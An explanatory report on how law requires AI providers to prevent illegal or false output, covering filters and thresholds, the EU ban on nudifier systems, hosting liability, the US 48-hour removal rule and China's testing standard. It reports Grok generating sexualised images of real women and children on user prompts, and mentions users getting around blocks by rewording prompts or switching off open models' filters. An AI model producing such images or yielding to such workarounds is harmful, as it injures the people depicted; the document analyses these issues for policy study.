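# Preventing AI systems from generating illegal or false information: provider duties and the limits of content filtering

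## What is a provider asked to prevent?

Generative AI is software that learns patterns from existing data and uses them to produce new text, images, audio or video. Its best-known products are chatbots such as ChatGPT, but it also imitates voices and writes the summaries that appear above search results. Lawmakers increasingly require the companies behind these products to stop them from producing some kinds of content. Since 2 December 2026, for example, the European Union has banned certain AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*. Courts have also begun to hear complaints from people and firms about false statements in AI-generated text. Illegal and false material overlap only in part, and a company cannot use the same rule to find both.

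### From prompt to output

A user submits a prompt, which may be a question, an instruction or a picture, and the system returns an output. Text output comes from a language model, which assigns every token (a word or fragment of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software then picks a token at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the answer is complete. Engineers call this random choice sampling. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that a setting called temperature controls it. The model should always produce the most likely token at a temperature of zero, while higher settings allow less likely ones to be chosen.

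Suppose a model completing the sentence "The capital of Australia is" assigns a probability of 95 per cent to "Canberra" and 5 per cent to "Sydney". If the software samples from these probabilities without adjusting them, about 50 of every 1,000 people who submit the sentence will read that the capital is Sydney. Nobody programmed this error, and a tester who tried the prompt once would probably miss it.

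The computer scientists Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, write the process as a function G(u, r), where u is the prompt and r is the seed, a string that settles all the random choices. The prompt and seed together determine the output, so a prompt alone has a set of possible outputs, which are the results of running the function with different seeds. Image generators also start from random numbers, so the same description typically yields a different picture each time.

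Setting the temperature to zero does not make answers fully repeatable in practice. The AI company Thinking Machines, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, traced the remaining variation mainly to server load. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chips add numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different sum, and that is enough to change which of two closely matched tokens scores higher. One person's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

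In 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced more than one billion active users and more than two million business customers, according to CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*. People don't approve each answer before it goes out, because at that scale only software can check them all.

### The model, the system and the people around them

GPT-5 is a model, a trained program that processes text, images and audio. ChatGPT is a system that, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. A company can therefore change what reaches the user by training the model differently or by adding another component around it.

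The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, assigns legal duties to people and organisations according to their role. *Article 3* in the European Commission's edition defines a provider as a person or organisation that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name, for payment or free of charge. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity.

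Suppose a software firm builds a customer-service chatbot on another company's model and sells it under its own brand, and an insurer puts the chatbot on its website. The company that trained the model is the model provider. The software firm is the system provider (the Act's term is "downstream provider"), the insurer is the deployer, and the customer who types a question is the user. One company can hold several of these roles, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

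Someone who generates pictures at home for private amusement is not a deployer under the Act, so the duties for deployers do not apply to that person, though criminal law may. That leaves the provider as the obvious party to regulate. But some providers limit their own control by publishing a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, for anyone to download. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, users can remove the safeguards from such a model much more easily than from one that runs only on its provider's servers, and the provider cannot recall the copies.

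### Criminal, unlawful and merely false

Some content is a crime to make, and child sexual abuse material is the clearest example. The new EU ban covers AI systems that generate it, except where national law recognises a defence for the conduct. Apart from such narrow defences, no purpose a user could give makes the output acceptable.

Other content is unlawful because of facts outside it. Under the EU's rule on intimate images, legality depends on whether the person in the picture freely and explicitly agreed to its making, so the same image can be lawful in one case and unlawful in another. Similarly, whether a sentence defames a firm depends on what the firm did, and whether a paragraph infringes copyright depends on who wrote it earlier and on what terms.

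False content is generally lawful. A chatbot that names Sydney as the capital of Australia misleads its user without breaking any law. However, a false statement about a named company may be defamatory and therefore unlawful.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Lawful** | "Canberra is the capital of Australia." | "Sydney is the capital of Australia." |
| **Unlawful** | An accurate news article, copied without a permission that the law requires | A claim that an honest publisher runs subscription scams |

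Both entries in the bottom row come from live disputes. The claim about scams appeared in Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for it and granted an interim injunction, as Vetrugno (2026) recounts in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*

The copying case, *Like Company v Google*, began in Hungary, where a press publisher objected to chatbot responses containing text partly identical to its website, according to the *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025) from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). On 3 November 2026 the court's Advocate General, who advises the judges before they rule, concluded that a chatbot's real-time reuse of press articles may infringe publishers' rights, as Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications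 in AI chatbot outputs* records. The publisher's complaint does not depend on any error in the text, so even a perfect fact-checker would have let the text through, just as a perfect detector of illegal content would let through the sentence about Sydney.

Pictures are harder to place in the table because a picture need not assert anything. The AI Act's definition of a deep fake depends on deception, since the image, audio or video must be one that would falsely appear authentic to a person. Its ban on intimate images depends instead on realism and the absence of consent. A realistic intimate image prominently labelled "made with AI" may therefore deceive nobody and still fall under the ban if there was no consent.

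### Filters, thresholds and refusals

A safeguard is any measure that makes a forbidden output less likely, from cleaning the training data to handling complaints. Much of the discussion concerns one safeguard, the content filter, which sits outside the model and inspects prompts or outputs, then passes or blocks them. The simplest filter is a list of banned phrases. More capable filters use a classifier, a trained model that assigns content to a category or estimates the probability that it belongs there.

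To turn a classifier's estimate into a decision, the provider picks a threshold, the score above which the filter blocks an output. If the classifier gives an output a 0.6 probability of being forbidden, the filter blocks it at a threshold of 0.5 but lets it through at 0.8. Letting a forbidden output through is a miss, or false negative, and blocking a permitted one is a false block, or false positive. Lowering the threshold never adds misses and may reduce them, but it can add false blocks.

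Amer and colleagues point out that a filter can stop all forbidden outputs by blocking everything, or avoid blocking any permitted ones by letting everything through. Neither filter is useful. A legal duty that counted only the forbidden outputs that got through would therefore reward a provider for blocking far too much, and a claim about a filter's success means little without both error rates.

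Unlike a block, a refusal comes from the model itself, which declines to do what the user asked, usually because its developer trained it to. The user may not notice the difference, since they get no answer either way. It matters to the provider because an engineer can adjust a filter's threshold without changing the model, whereas changing what the model refuses usually takes more training or new instructions. Models also refuse requests they should have answered, an error called over-refusal.

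Providers commonly use content filters and train models to refuse harmful requests, but some harmful output still gets through. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates content filters as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, but notes they need extra computing power and remain vulnerable to some attacks. It also concludes that developers cannot fully prevent even well-known and plainly harmful behaviour, such as giving users instructions for committing crimes.

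### Composing content and hosting it

EU law on unlawful online content predates chatbots and was first written for a different kind of business, services that transmit, temporarily copy or store information from other people. The early rules exempted these services from liability, under conditions, when their role was technical, automatic and passive, as Ershad Tavanadoost (2026) describes in *Reconceptualizing Information Society Services (ISS) in the Era of Generative AI*. The Digital Services Act of 2022, the EU's current law on online platforms, kept the main elements of these rules. A platform that stores users' posts is a host. It has no general duty to check posts before they appear, and it normally becomes liable when it learns of a specific unlawful post and fails to act.

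The Act defines hosting as storing information that a user provides, at that user's request. A post on a social network fits this definition, but a chatbot's answer does not, because the system composes it. The legal scholar Feng observes in *Liability of Generative AI for Outputs* that the user supplies only the prompt, so the host's protection does not apply directly.

In a Munich defamation case, Google argued that AI Overviews merely aggregated information from third parties and that the Digital Services Act should protect it as a hosting provider, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that the court rejected this argument because the summaries use their own words, they contained claims found in no source, and treating them as search results would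 leave victims without a legal remedy. Someone defamed by an ordinary search result can pursue whoever wrote the linked page, but this is impossible when no page contains the claim. Google also argued that users could check the links for themselves. The court answered that each overview was "a self-contained statement with independently comprehensible content", as the German broadcaster DW reported.

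Feng nonetheless thinks that the law on hosts is the better model for liability under German law. On this view, the system rather than the provider actively makes the infringing output, and a general-purpose model has so many uses that its developer can hardly foresee each harmful result. The provider should therefore be liable for carelessness, which normally means failing to act after a rights-holder or a trusted third party has notified it. It should have to monitor proactively only where the risk of infringement is higher. German law has a precedent in search-engine autocomplete, where the Federal Court of Justice treats the search company as directly responsible but generally requires that it first know of the violation.

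This is a serious argument about fairness, but the comparison with hosts is weaker when it comes to remedies. A host that receives a complaint can delete the post, but a provider has no stored sentence to delete, because the system composes a new one for each prompt and may repeat the same false claim in different words. Feng accepts this by giving providers a duty to prevent further infringing outputs once one has occurred, which requires more than deletion.

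Recent rulings have also narrowed the protection for hosts. On 16 June 2026 the Court of Justice held that a service can rely on this protection only while its role over stored content is purely passive, according to Potter Clarkson's *CJEU rules on hosting defence for EU platforms*. A month later, according to the CJEU's *Multimedia platforms* (2026), the court found that Google may be liable for YouTube videos promoting online gambling, whose creator shared advertising revenue with the company. If a revenue-sharing agreement can put a host's protection at risk, a company whose system writes the text has a weak claim to that protection.

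The older rules also apply at a later stage. The Digital Services Act mainly concerns how content spreads on platforms, as the campaign group AlgorithmWatch argued in *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) when calling for a ban on systems that create sexualised deepfakes. A duty to prevent applies before anyone has seen the output or complained about it.

That leaves a provider with two separate problems. The first is enforcing a rule, which requires software that can take a description of the forbidden outputs and apply it to new text and images, including those that users have tried hard to obtain. Amer and colleagues study only this problem and take the set of forbidden outputs as given. The second problem is stating a rule for falsehood. A statute can name a category of forbidden images, but no single test determines what is false across all the subjects a general-purpose system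 answers questions about, such as medicine, football and last night's news.

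## What does the law mean by "prevent"?

Developers cannot yet completely stop even plainly harmful outputs, so a law that tells providers to prevent an output must also settle what happens when one gets through. Legislators can require providers to guarantee the result, take reasonable measures, keep errors within a fixed rate, or correct an output after being notified of it.

### Four forms of the duty

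Suppose an image service produces 10 million pictures a month. It uses the best safeguards available, but 200 forbidden pictures (0.002 per cent) still get through. A woman depicted in one of them reports it on Monday, and the service deletes it on Tuesday. Whether the company has broken the law depends on what kind of duty the law imposes.

| Form of the duty | The provider is in breach if | Result for the image service |
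|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed result | a forbidden output appears | 200 breaches |
| Reasonable measures | its precautions fall short of what the law expects | No breach, if the best available safeguards are good enough |
| Tolerated error rate | the share of forbidden outputs exceeds a limit, say 0.01 per cent | No breach |
| Correction after notice | it fails to act in time on a report | No breach |

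French lawyers distinguish a duty to guarantee a result (*obligation de résultat*) from a duty to take proper care (*obligation de moyens*). A surgeon normally owes a patient the second kind of duty and does not guarantee a cure.

A provider that must guarantee the result can comply only by blocking almost everything or closing the service. A fixed error rate, which China's standard for generative AI uses, is easier to check, but the outcome depends on which prompts the testers choose. A company that meets the limit also has no legal reason to improve. Correction after notice burdens providers least, but it does nothing for the other people in the example, who never found their pictures. A duty to take reasonable measures avoids these problems but is vague, so a provider cannot be sure in advance which precautions a regulator will accept.

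### The EU test, clause by clause

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets out a duty of reasonable measures in unusual detail. It added two points to the list of prohibited practices in Article 5(1) of the AI Act. Point (ba) covers realistic intimate material of an identifiable person who has not consented, and point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material. Both prohibit placing on the market, putting into service, or using a system that generates such material.

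Read alone, these points look absolute. But a new paragraph 1a, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, limits the ban on marketing. A provider breaches it only if one of these descriptions fits the system:

- generating the forbidden material is its intended purpose; or
- the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to "reliably prevent" it and to correct misuse.

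Intended purpose is the simpler test. It fits a "nudifier", a site or app that offers to undress the people in uploaded photographs. A provider may still offer a tool for making sexual images of real adults, but recital 12 of the regulation calls for reliable means of collecting and demonstrating the depicted person's consent. (Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles of an EU law. They guide its interpretation but do not bind anyone by themselves.)

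Few of the existing sites seem to have such means. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found that nine of the 10 most-visited nudifier sites were still open to visitors in Germany and Italy on the morning of 2 December. The sites relied mainly on checkboxes and pop-ups in which users confirmed they had consent. In a test of 10 sites using an AI-generated picture of a person, none rejected the picture because of its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six displayed a nude result for free. Since the person was not real, the test could not establish how the sites would treat a photograph of someone who had refused. However, a checkbox records only the uploader's claim, which is poor evidence that the person pictured agreed.

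The rest of the test matters more for providers of general-purpose chatbots and image generators, who do not intend their systems for abuse. An outcome can be foreseeable because of the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functions. For example, any provider that offers a button for editing photographs of people can anticipate that some users will abuse it.

If a forbidden picture appeared once and nobody can obtain anything like it again, it is not "reproducible" and the condition is not met. But the regulation sets no minimum rate, and image generators start from random numbers, so the same prompt can produce different pictures. If a prompt yields a forbidden picture in one run out of 1,000, a user who submits it 1,000 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one. A regulator and a provider could reasonably disagree about whether that counts as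 reproducible.

The condition about technical modification protects a provider when someone else rebuilds its system for abuse. Rewording a prompt doesn't modify the system, so a provider isn't excused because users had to phrase their requests cleverly. Retraining a downloaded model does modify it. According to *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026), anyone who deliberately alters an open model, for instance by removing its safeguards, becomes responsible for the result as a new system. This situation is already common enough to matter, since at least two of the sites that Mantzarlis examined sent photographs to a model labelled Qwen, the name of an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Some open image models come with a filter that a user can switch off by changing a line of code. It is hard to say whether that counts as a significant modification,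 because the regulation does not define "significant".

### Which safeguards are adequate?

Recital 12 gives examples of what a provider can do at each stage. Before release, it can clean the training data and train the model to refuse. While the system runs, it can check prompts, control outputs, and classify and filter content. It can also restrict how people use the system, detect abuse and let people report material for removal. The measures need only be reasonable for the specific system, so the listed steps are not compulsory.

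Adequate measures must both match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the forbidden material. A company therefore cannot defend a weak filter by showing that its competitors' filters are just as weak. Nor can it rely on a good result for long, because safeguards that were adequate in 2026 may fall short in 2027 as the state of the art advances, even if the product has not changed. The provider also has reason to keep test results, since the word "demonstrably" means it will need evidence if a regulator asks.

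The recital is more lenient than the article. The article's "reliably prevent" sounds close to a guaranteed result, whereas the recital's "sufficiently reduce" allows for some forbidden outputs. The recital adds that the reduction must hold "in each specific case". This more plausibly means each system under examination than each picture, because the same sentence requires measures suited to the specific system and because a likelihood describes many runs rather than one picture. If it meant each picture, the recital would again require a guarantee. The regulation gives no figure for how much reduction is sufficient.

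The European Union regulation also requires providers to anticipate attempts to get around their safeguards and take reasonable measures against them. This duty covers attempts that are reasonably foreseeable and need no significant technical modification. When someone observes or reports a successful attempt, the provider must correct the problem. What a provider can correct depends on how it released the system. A provider that runs its system behind a web interface can follow up cases of misuse, but a provider cannot recall a model that users have downloaded. The recital expressly makes allowance for open-source releases.

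### Unsafe systems and deliberate users

A provider breaches the ban by marketing an inadequately protected system, so one forbidden picture does not prove a breach. In the earlier example, the service could have let 200 forbidden pictures through and still have complied. Conversely, a regulator could act against a photo editor with no safeguards even if nobody had misused it yet, provided the misuse was foreseeable and the result reproducible.

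Unlike a provider, a deployer such as an advertising agency that uses an image generator breaches the ban only if it uses the system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. The agency does not breach the ban if it produces such a picture by accident, or if it makes ordinary advertisements with a system whose provider neglected its safeguards. It does breach the ban if it deliberately gets around good safeguards to make such material, even if the provider did everything the law requires.

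The ban on intimate material covers only realistic depictions of exposed intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. A realistic face or voice can be enough, even if the scene is implausible. The ban does not cover cartoons, physically impossible bodies, pictures of partially nude people whose intimate parts stay covered, or edits that only brighten an existing intimate picture or change its background. Under recital 12, a doctor may also use AI-generated anatomical images to treat an unconscious patient who cannot consent.

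The largest possible fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). National market surveillance authorities enforce the ban against most systems. Germany gave the task to its Federal Network Agency, which has received more than 40 new posts for its AI duties, Köver reports. Under the European Union regulation, the European Commission's AI Office instead supervises systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group. The Commission is also responsible for systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine.

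Small nudifier sites are harder to reach, so the Commission has also approached the companies through which users find them. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission demanded information from Apple, Google and Meta about how they keep such apps from spreading on their platforms, according to *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (Benton, 2026).

### From the 2023 proposal to the Grok images

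EU lawmakers had earlier considered a much broader duty. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a negotiating position on the AI Act that covered foundation models, the large models on which other companies build products. It would have required providers of foundation models for generative AI to train and design them with adequate safeguards against generating content that breaches EU law. The clause tied these safeguards to the state of the art and preserved freedom of expression, but it covered every kind of illegal content, from abuse images to defamation and copyright infringement.

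Parliament and the national governments dropped this clause from the Act they adopted in 2024. The final rules require providers of general-purpose models to have technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce risks. The dropped clause would have been hard to apply. A developer can train a model to refuse requests for a recognisable type of image, but cannot determine during training whether a future sentence about a named firm will be defamatory.

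The 2024 list of prohibited practices did not mention nudifiers either, although such apps had been spreading for years. They drew the most public attention through Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that is built into the social network X. Vergnolle (2026) recounts in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that in late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask Grok to alter photographs of real people with short text prompts. Users had it undress children and put them in sexualised positions. Jaruszewski (2026) reports in *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* that by 7 January Musk faced possible legal consequences, but Grok was still producing sexualised pictures of prominent women and minors. Two days later, X restricted the feature to paying subscribers, and the following week it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures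 of real people to put them in revealing clothing.

The best-known estimates of the scale come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. It drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok had produced on X between 29 December and 8 January. From this sample, it estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 that appeared to depict children. The figure for children rests on roughly 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could make it about a fifth too high or too low. The *New York Times* counted only sexualised images of women and estimated at least 1.8 million over nine days.

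Vergnolle describes the 23,000 images as child sexual abuse material and treats the number as a minimum. The researchers' category was wider and included people in underwear or swimwear. They did not examine the prompts, so they could not establish how many pictures altered a photograph of a real person without consent.

Under these definitions, the new ban would not cover one kind of image that was common during the episode. A realistic picture of a colleague in an ordinary bikini, made without her agreement, falls outside point (ba) because it reveals no intimate parts and shows no sexual activity. National laws on privacy or image rights may still give her a remedy.

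### What platform law adds

The Commission opened an investigation into X and Grok under the Digital Services Act in January 2026 and had reached no decision by 3 December. Besides its rules on hosting, the Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create for society. Vergnolle examined X's three annual risk reports and found that none of them assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have included it.

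The duty to reduce risks also requires reasonable measures, but it concerns the whole platform rather than the safeguards of one AI system. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), for example, concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, some of which use AI-generated images of public figures who supposedly grew rich from an investment. The Commission provisionally found that Meta failed to take "proportionate, reasonable, and effective" measures. Its evidence includes poor detection of fake accounts, inadequate reporting tools and a risk that hardly changed over four annual reports. Meta can still reply, and a final decision against it could bring a fine of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover.

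Vergnolle asks whether the EU needed another prohibition or should have enforced the rules it had. Enforcement might have been enough for X. But the Digital Services Act's strongest duties apply only to the largest platforms, and *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that most intimate deepfakes are on small, often offshore sites. The AI Act's ban has no minimum size, so it applies to those sites, at least in law. For a system built into a very large platform, recital 32 of the European Union regulation makes the platform's own risk assessment and audits the starting point, and the AI Office can still enforce the ban afterwards.

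The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act 2023 requires online services to protect users from illegal content. Its regulator, Ofcom, began a formal investigation of X in January 2026 after widespread reports of sexualised deepfakes of adults and minors (The News International, *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*, 2026). Ofcom (2026) published an update on the Grok investigation on 14 October. The Act mainly regulates services on which users share content, so it applies to pictures that Grok posts on X. But in February Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, because of the way the Act deals with chatbots.

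British measures since then have also focused on sharing. In September Ofcom (2026) warned technology firms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. One measure it proposed is hash matching. Digital Watch's *UK regulator updates online safety guidance on AI-generated intimate imagery* describes how this turns a known image into a digital identifier so that a platform can recognise repeated uploads. Hash matching can stop an identified deepfake from reappearing, but it cannot recognise a newly generated one, because no identifier for it exists yet.

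### Removal within 48 hours

The United States chose to require platforms to remove certain content after they are notified of it. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people, including realistic AI-generated ones, without their consent. Platforms that host users' content must also offer a way to report such images. After a valid request, a platform has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty, which has applied since May 2026.

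This duty is much clearer than the EU test. A platform knows which image the request concerns and when the deadline expires, and nobody has to decide whether its safeguards match the state of the art. Shultz and colleagues note that British rules now set the same deadline, whereas the EU has no fixed one. But the removal duty does not require the company that built the image generator to change anything. A user whose image is removed can make another, and the new version may not be an identical copy.

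Removal also depends on someone finding the image. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to deepfake pornography. The count of 50 includes old search results and pages that merely advertise a nudifier beside a politician's biography. The researchers found manipulated sexual images still online for eight members, all women. To make full use of a right to removal, a politician would have to run a similar search regularly, and private individuals rarely have staff who could do that for them.

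A notice system can also lead platforms to remove too much. The US Act protects them from liability when they remove an image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful, but they risk enforcement if they wrongly keep one. With two days to decide, a platform is safer deleting the image.

### Do vague duties lead to too much blocking?

Critics make a similar objection to the EU ban. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of online rights groups, warns in *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position with Amnesty International, Access Now and other groups, that a broadly drafted ban can encourage over-filtering. The groups expect this to harm sex workers, adults who make consensual sexual content, people looking for information about sexual health, and security researchers, among others. They accept that the harms the ban targets are severe, but object to liability that arises merely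 because third parties can manipulate or adapt a general-purpose system.

If failing to block a forbidden picture costs a provider 99 times as much as blocking a lawful one, the provider saves money by blocking every picture with more than a 1 per cent chance of being forbidden, even though almost 99 out of 100 pictures just above that threshold are lawful. A cautious lawyer is more likely to assume that a miss could be expensive when the duty is vague.

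In recital 14, the European Union legislators defend the ban as a justified and closely tailored restriction on freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business. For material depicting adults, the ban covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, exempts material made with consent, and applies only where the system increases nudity or explicitness. Providers of systems with other purposes need only take reasonable and adequate measures. This gives them less reason to block everything, because they are fined for poor safeguards and not automatically for each failure. It also meets part of EDRi's demand, since a well-protected system does not become illegal when a user tricks it.

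The defence is less convincing on consent. A narrow definition helps only if software can apply it, and a picture does not show whether the person in it agreed. To avoid verifying consent, a general-purpose provider can refuse all requests for realistic nudity of real people. Köver notes that OpenAI and Google already block prompts for images of a person naked or in a sexual act, although users can get around these blocks. Consenting adults then lose a lawful use, and the ban does not require providers to count or limit such false blocks. Many people will consider this loss acceptable for this kind of image. The same approach would do far more damage if lawmakers extended it to defamation or copyright, where lawful and unlawful texts can look alike and the lawful ones include journalism.

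EDRi also complains that the ban emphasises body parts and identifiability when the real issue is consent. That criticism is hard to reconcile with point (ba), which is breached only if there was no explicit consent.

The network's criticism of the process is more convincing. The Commission could have used the annual review of prohibited practices under Article 112 of the AI Act to consult the people affected and propose a new prohibition. Lawmakers instead added the ban to the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission had presented as technical simplification and which also postponed other safeguards. EDRi argues that this sets a precedent for reopening settled rights without proper scrutiny, and that a popular ban made a deregulatory package look protective. The legislators said they acted because the technology had spread since 2024, which is a reason for a ban but not for putting it in the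 omnibus.

Guidance on the new terms has also come late. The Commission opened a consultation on draft guidelines when the ban took effect, and it runs until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Providers must therefore comply with the "reasonable and adequate" requirement while the Commission is still collecting opinions on how to interpret the ban.

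## How does China turn the duty into a test?

Providers in Europe are waiting for guidance on what "reasonable and adequate" means, but China already has a national standard with numerical requirements. In effect since 1 November 2025, it sets how many questions a test of a generative AI service needs, how many answers the testers must sample and what share of those answers may be bad. The standard supports a 2023 regulation, whose first draft required AI output to be true. The final text requires only effective measures to make the output more accurate.

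### From true output to more accurate output

In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published draft rules on generative AI for comment. Article 4 required generated content to be "true and accurate" and required providers to take measures against false information (English text from DigiChina, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023). No provider could have guaranteed true output, even with such measures. The draft made no exception for harmless mistakes, and Article 5 held the provider responsible as the producer of the content.

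The final rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, took effect on 15 August 2023. They require effective measures, suited to the type of service, to make generated content more accurate and reliable. The draft prohibited "false information", but the final text prohibits information that is both false and harmful, so it does not cover a harmless error such as naming the wrong capital of Australia. The wording remained absolute for other forbidden content, such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system.

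A provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model through retraining or similar steps, and report the matter to the authorities. This goes further than the American 48-hour rule, which does not require changes to the image generator. The draft had allowed three months for retraining and set a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about €13,000 at the time) for serious cases that no other law covered. The final text omits both and relies on penalties in existing laws such as the Cybersecurity Law.

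The Interim Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China. As Pan and Xu explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the CAC before launch. But the Interim Measures do not state how well a system must perform.

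### What the standard measures

The standard, GB/T 45654-2025, supplies the missing figures. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The letters GB/T mean that the standard is recommended rather than compulsory, but its introduction links it to the filing procedure, so a company that wants to launch a chatbot has good reason to meet it. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek were among the organisations that drafted it, so some companies helped to write the test they now take.

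An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight breaches of "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert state power, harm to the national image, pornography, and false and harmful information;
- nine kinds of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, gender or health;
- five commercial violations, such as copyright infringement;
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation and breach of privacy;
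- two failures of quality, inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, which matter mainly in sensitive services.

The checks begin with the training data. Before collecting data from a source, the provider examines a random sample and must reject the source if more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It repeats this check after collection and then filters everything that remains. People then inspect at least 4,000 of the filtered items, and at least 96 per cent must be clean.

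Testing also requires a keyword library and three banks of questions. The library must have at least 10,000 entries and weekly updates. The main bank must have at least 2,000 questions, covering all 31 risks and every language and medium that the service offers. The other two must have at least 500 questions each, one with questions that the model should refuse and the other with questions that it should answer. All three banks need monthly updates. The standard supplies none of the questions, so a provider that assesses its own service can write them itself.

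| What the testers check | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to risky questions, judged by people | 1,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Answers to risky questions, judged by software | 1,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The EU ban on intimate images sets no limit on false blocks like the one in the bottom row. The Chinese standard requires models to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously invite illegal content, and to answer all others. The bank of questions that models should answer must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health. A general-purpose chatbot therefore cannot pass by refusing every question about China.

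The 90 per cent mark, which the standard calls the qualified rate, applies to the model's output before any other processing, so a provider cannot raise a failing score by adding a filter. The score therefore does not show what users see. If a model gives risky answers to 10 per cent of the test questions and a filter catches nine-tenths of those answers, users would see risky answers to only 1 per cent of the questions. The standard requires providers to screen users' prompts, employ monitoring staff and announce that they may suspend users who keep entering illegal content. It sets no pass mark for these measures, so a service can meet every numerical target with a poor filter.

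### A narrow test for falsehood

Falsehood appears in three places in the standard, and the strictness differs greatly between them.

A false answer counts against any service's qualified rate if it is also harmful. An invented report of a bank collapse could count as harmful, because people who believe it may rush to withdraw their savings. The standard does not define "harmful" or explain how a tester should decide whether a claim is false, so whoever prepares the assessment sets those criteria.

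For ordinary errors, the provider must use technical measures to bring the output closer to common scientific knowledge and "mainstream perception". Testers check this by reading the provider's technical documents. They do not have to count wrong answers, and the standard sets no maximum error rate. A chatbot that always names the wrong capital could therefore pass if its developer had documented some method for improving accuracy.

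Inaccuracy counts as one of the 31 risks mainly when AI is used for sensitive purposes, such as medical information, psychological counselling, financial information or critical infrastructure. Even then, the content must be "grossly inconsistent" with common scientific knowledge or mainstream perception. A tester could fail a medical chatbot's answer for recommending antibiotics as a cure for influenza, but a slightly outdated dosage would be harder to classify, even though it could do more harm.

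Both the general duty and the sensitive-service test compare an answer with what most people or experts accept. This is easier to check than truth, but an accepted answer can still be false. The standard has no guidance for cases where scientific knowledge and mainstream perception conflict.

### What 285 out of 300 proves

A model that refuses 285 of 300 questions from the must-refuse bank scores 95 per cent and passes. But another 300 questions of the same kind would probably give a slightly different score. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the model's true refusal rate runs from about 92 to 97 per cent.

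If a model refuses each question independently with probability *p*, its true refusal rate, then the number of refusals in 300 questions follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 300 tosses of a biased coin. The chance of passing is the sum of the probabilities of 285 to 300 refusals.

| True refusal rate | Chance of passing with 300 questions |
|---|---|
| 91% | Less than 1% |
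| 93% | 10% |
| 94% | 28% |
| 95% | 57% |
| 96% | 85% |
| 97% | 98% |

A model with a true rate of 93 per cent is below the required level but still passes about one time in ten. The standard does not limit the number of attempts, so a provider could draw three fresh samples and keep the best result, which raises the chance of passing to more than one in four. A model that exactly meets the requirement fails by chance more than two times in five. The same figures apply to the limit on unnecessary refusals, where a model that wrongly refuses 7 per cent of questions has a one-in-ten chance of passing.

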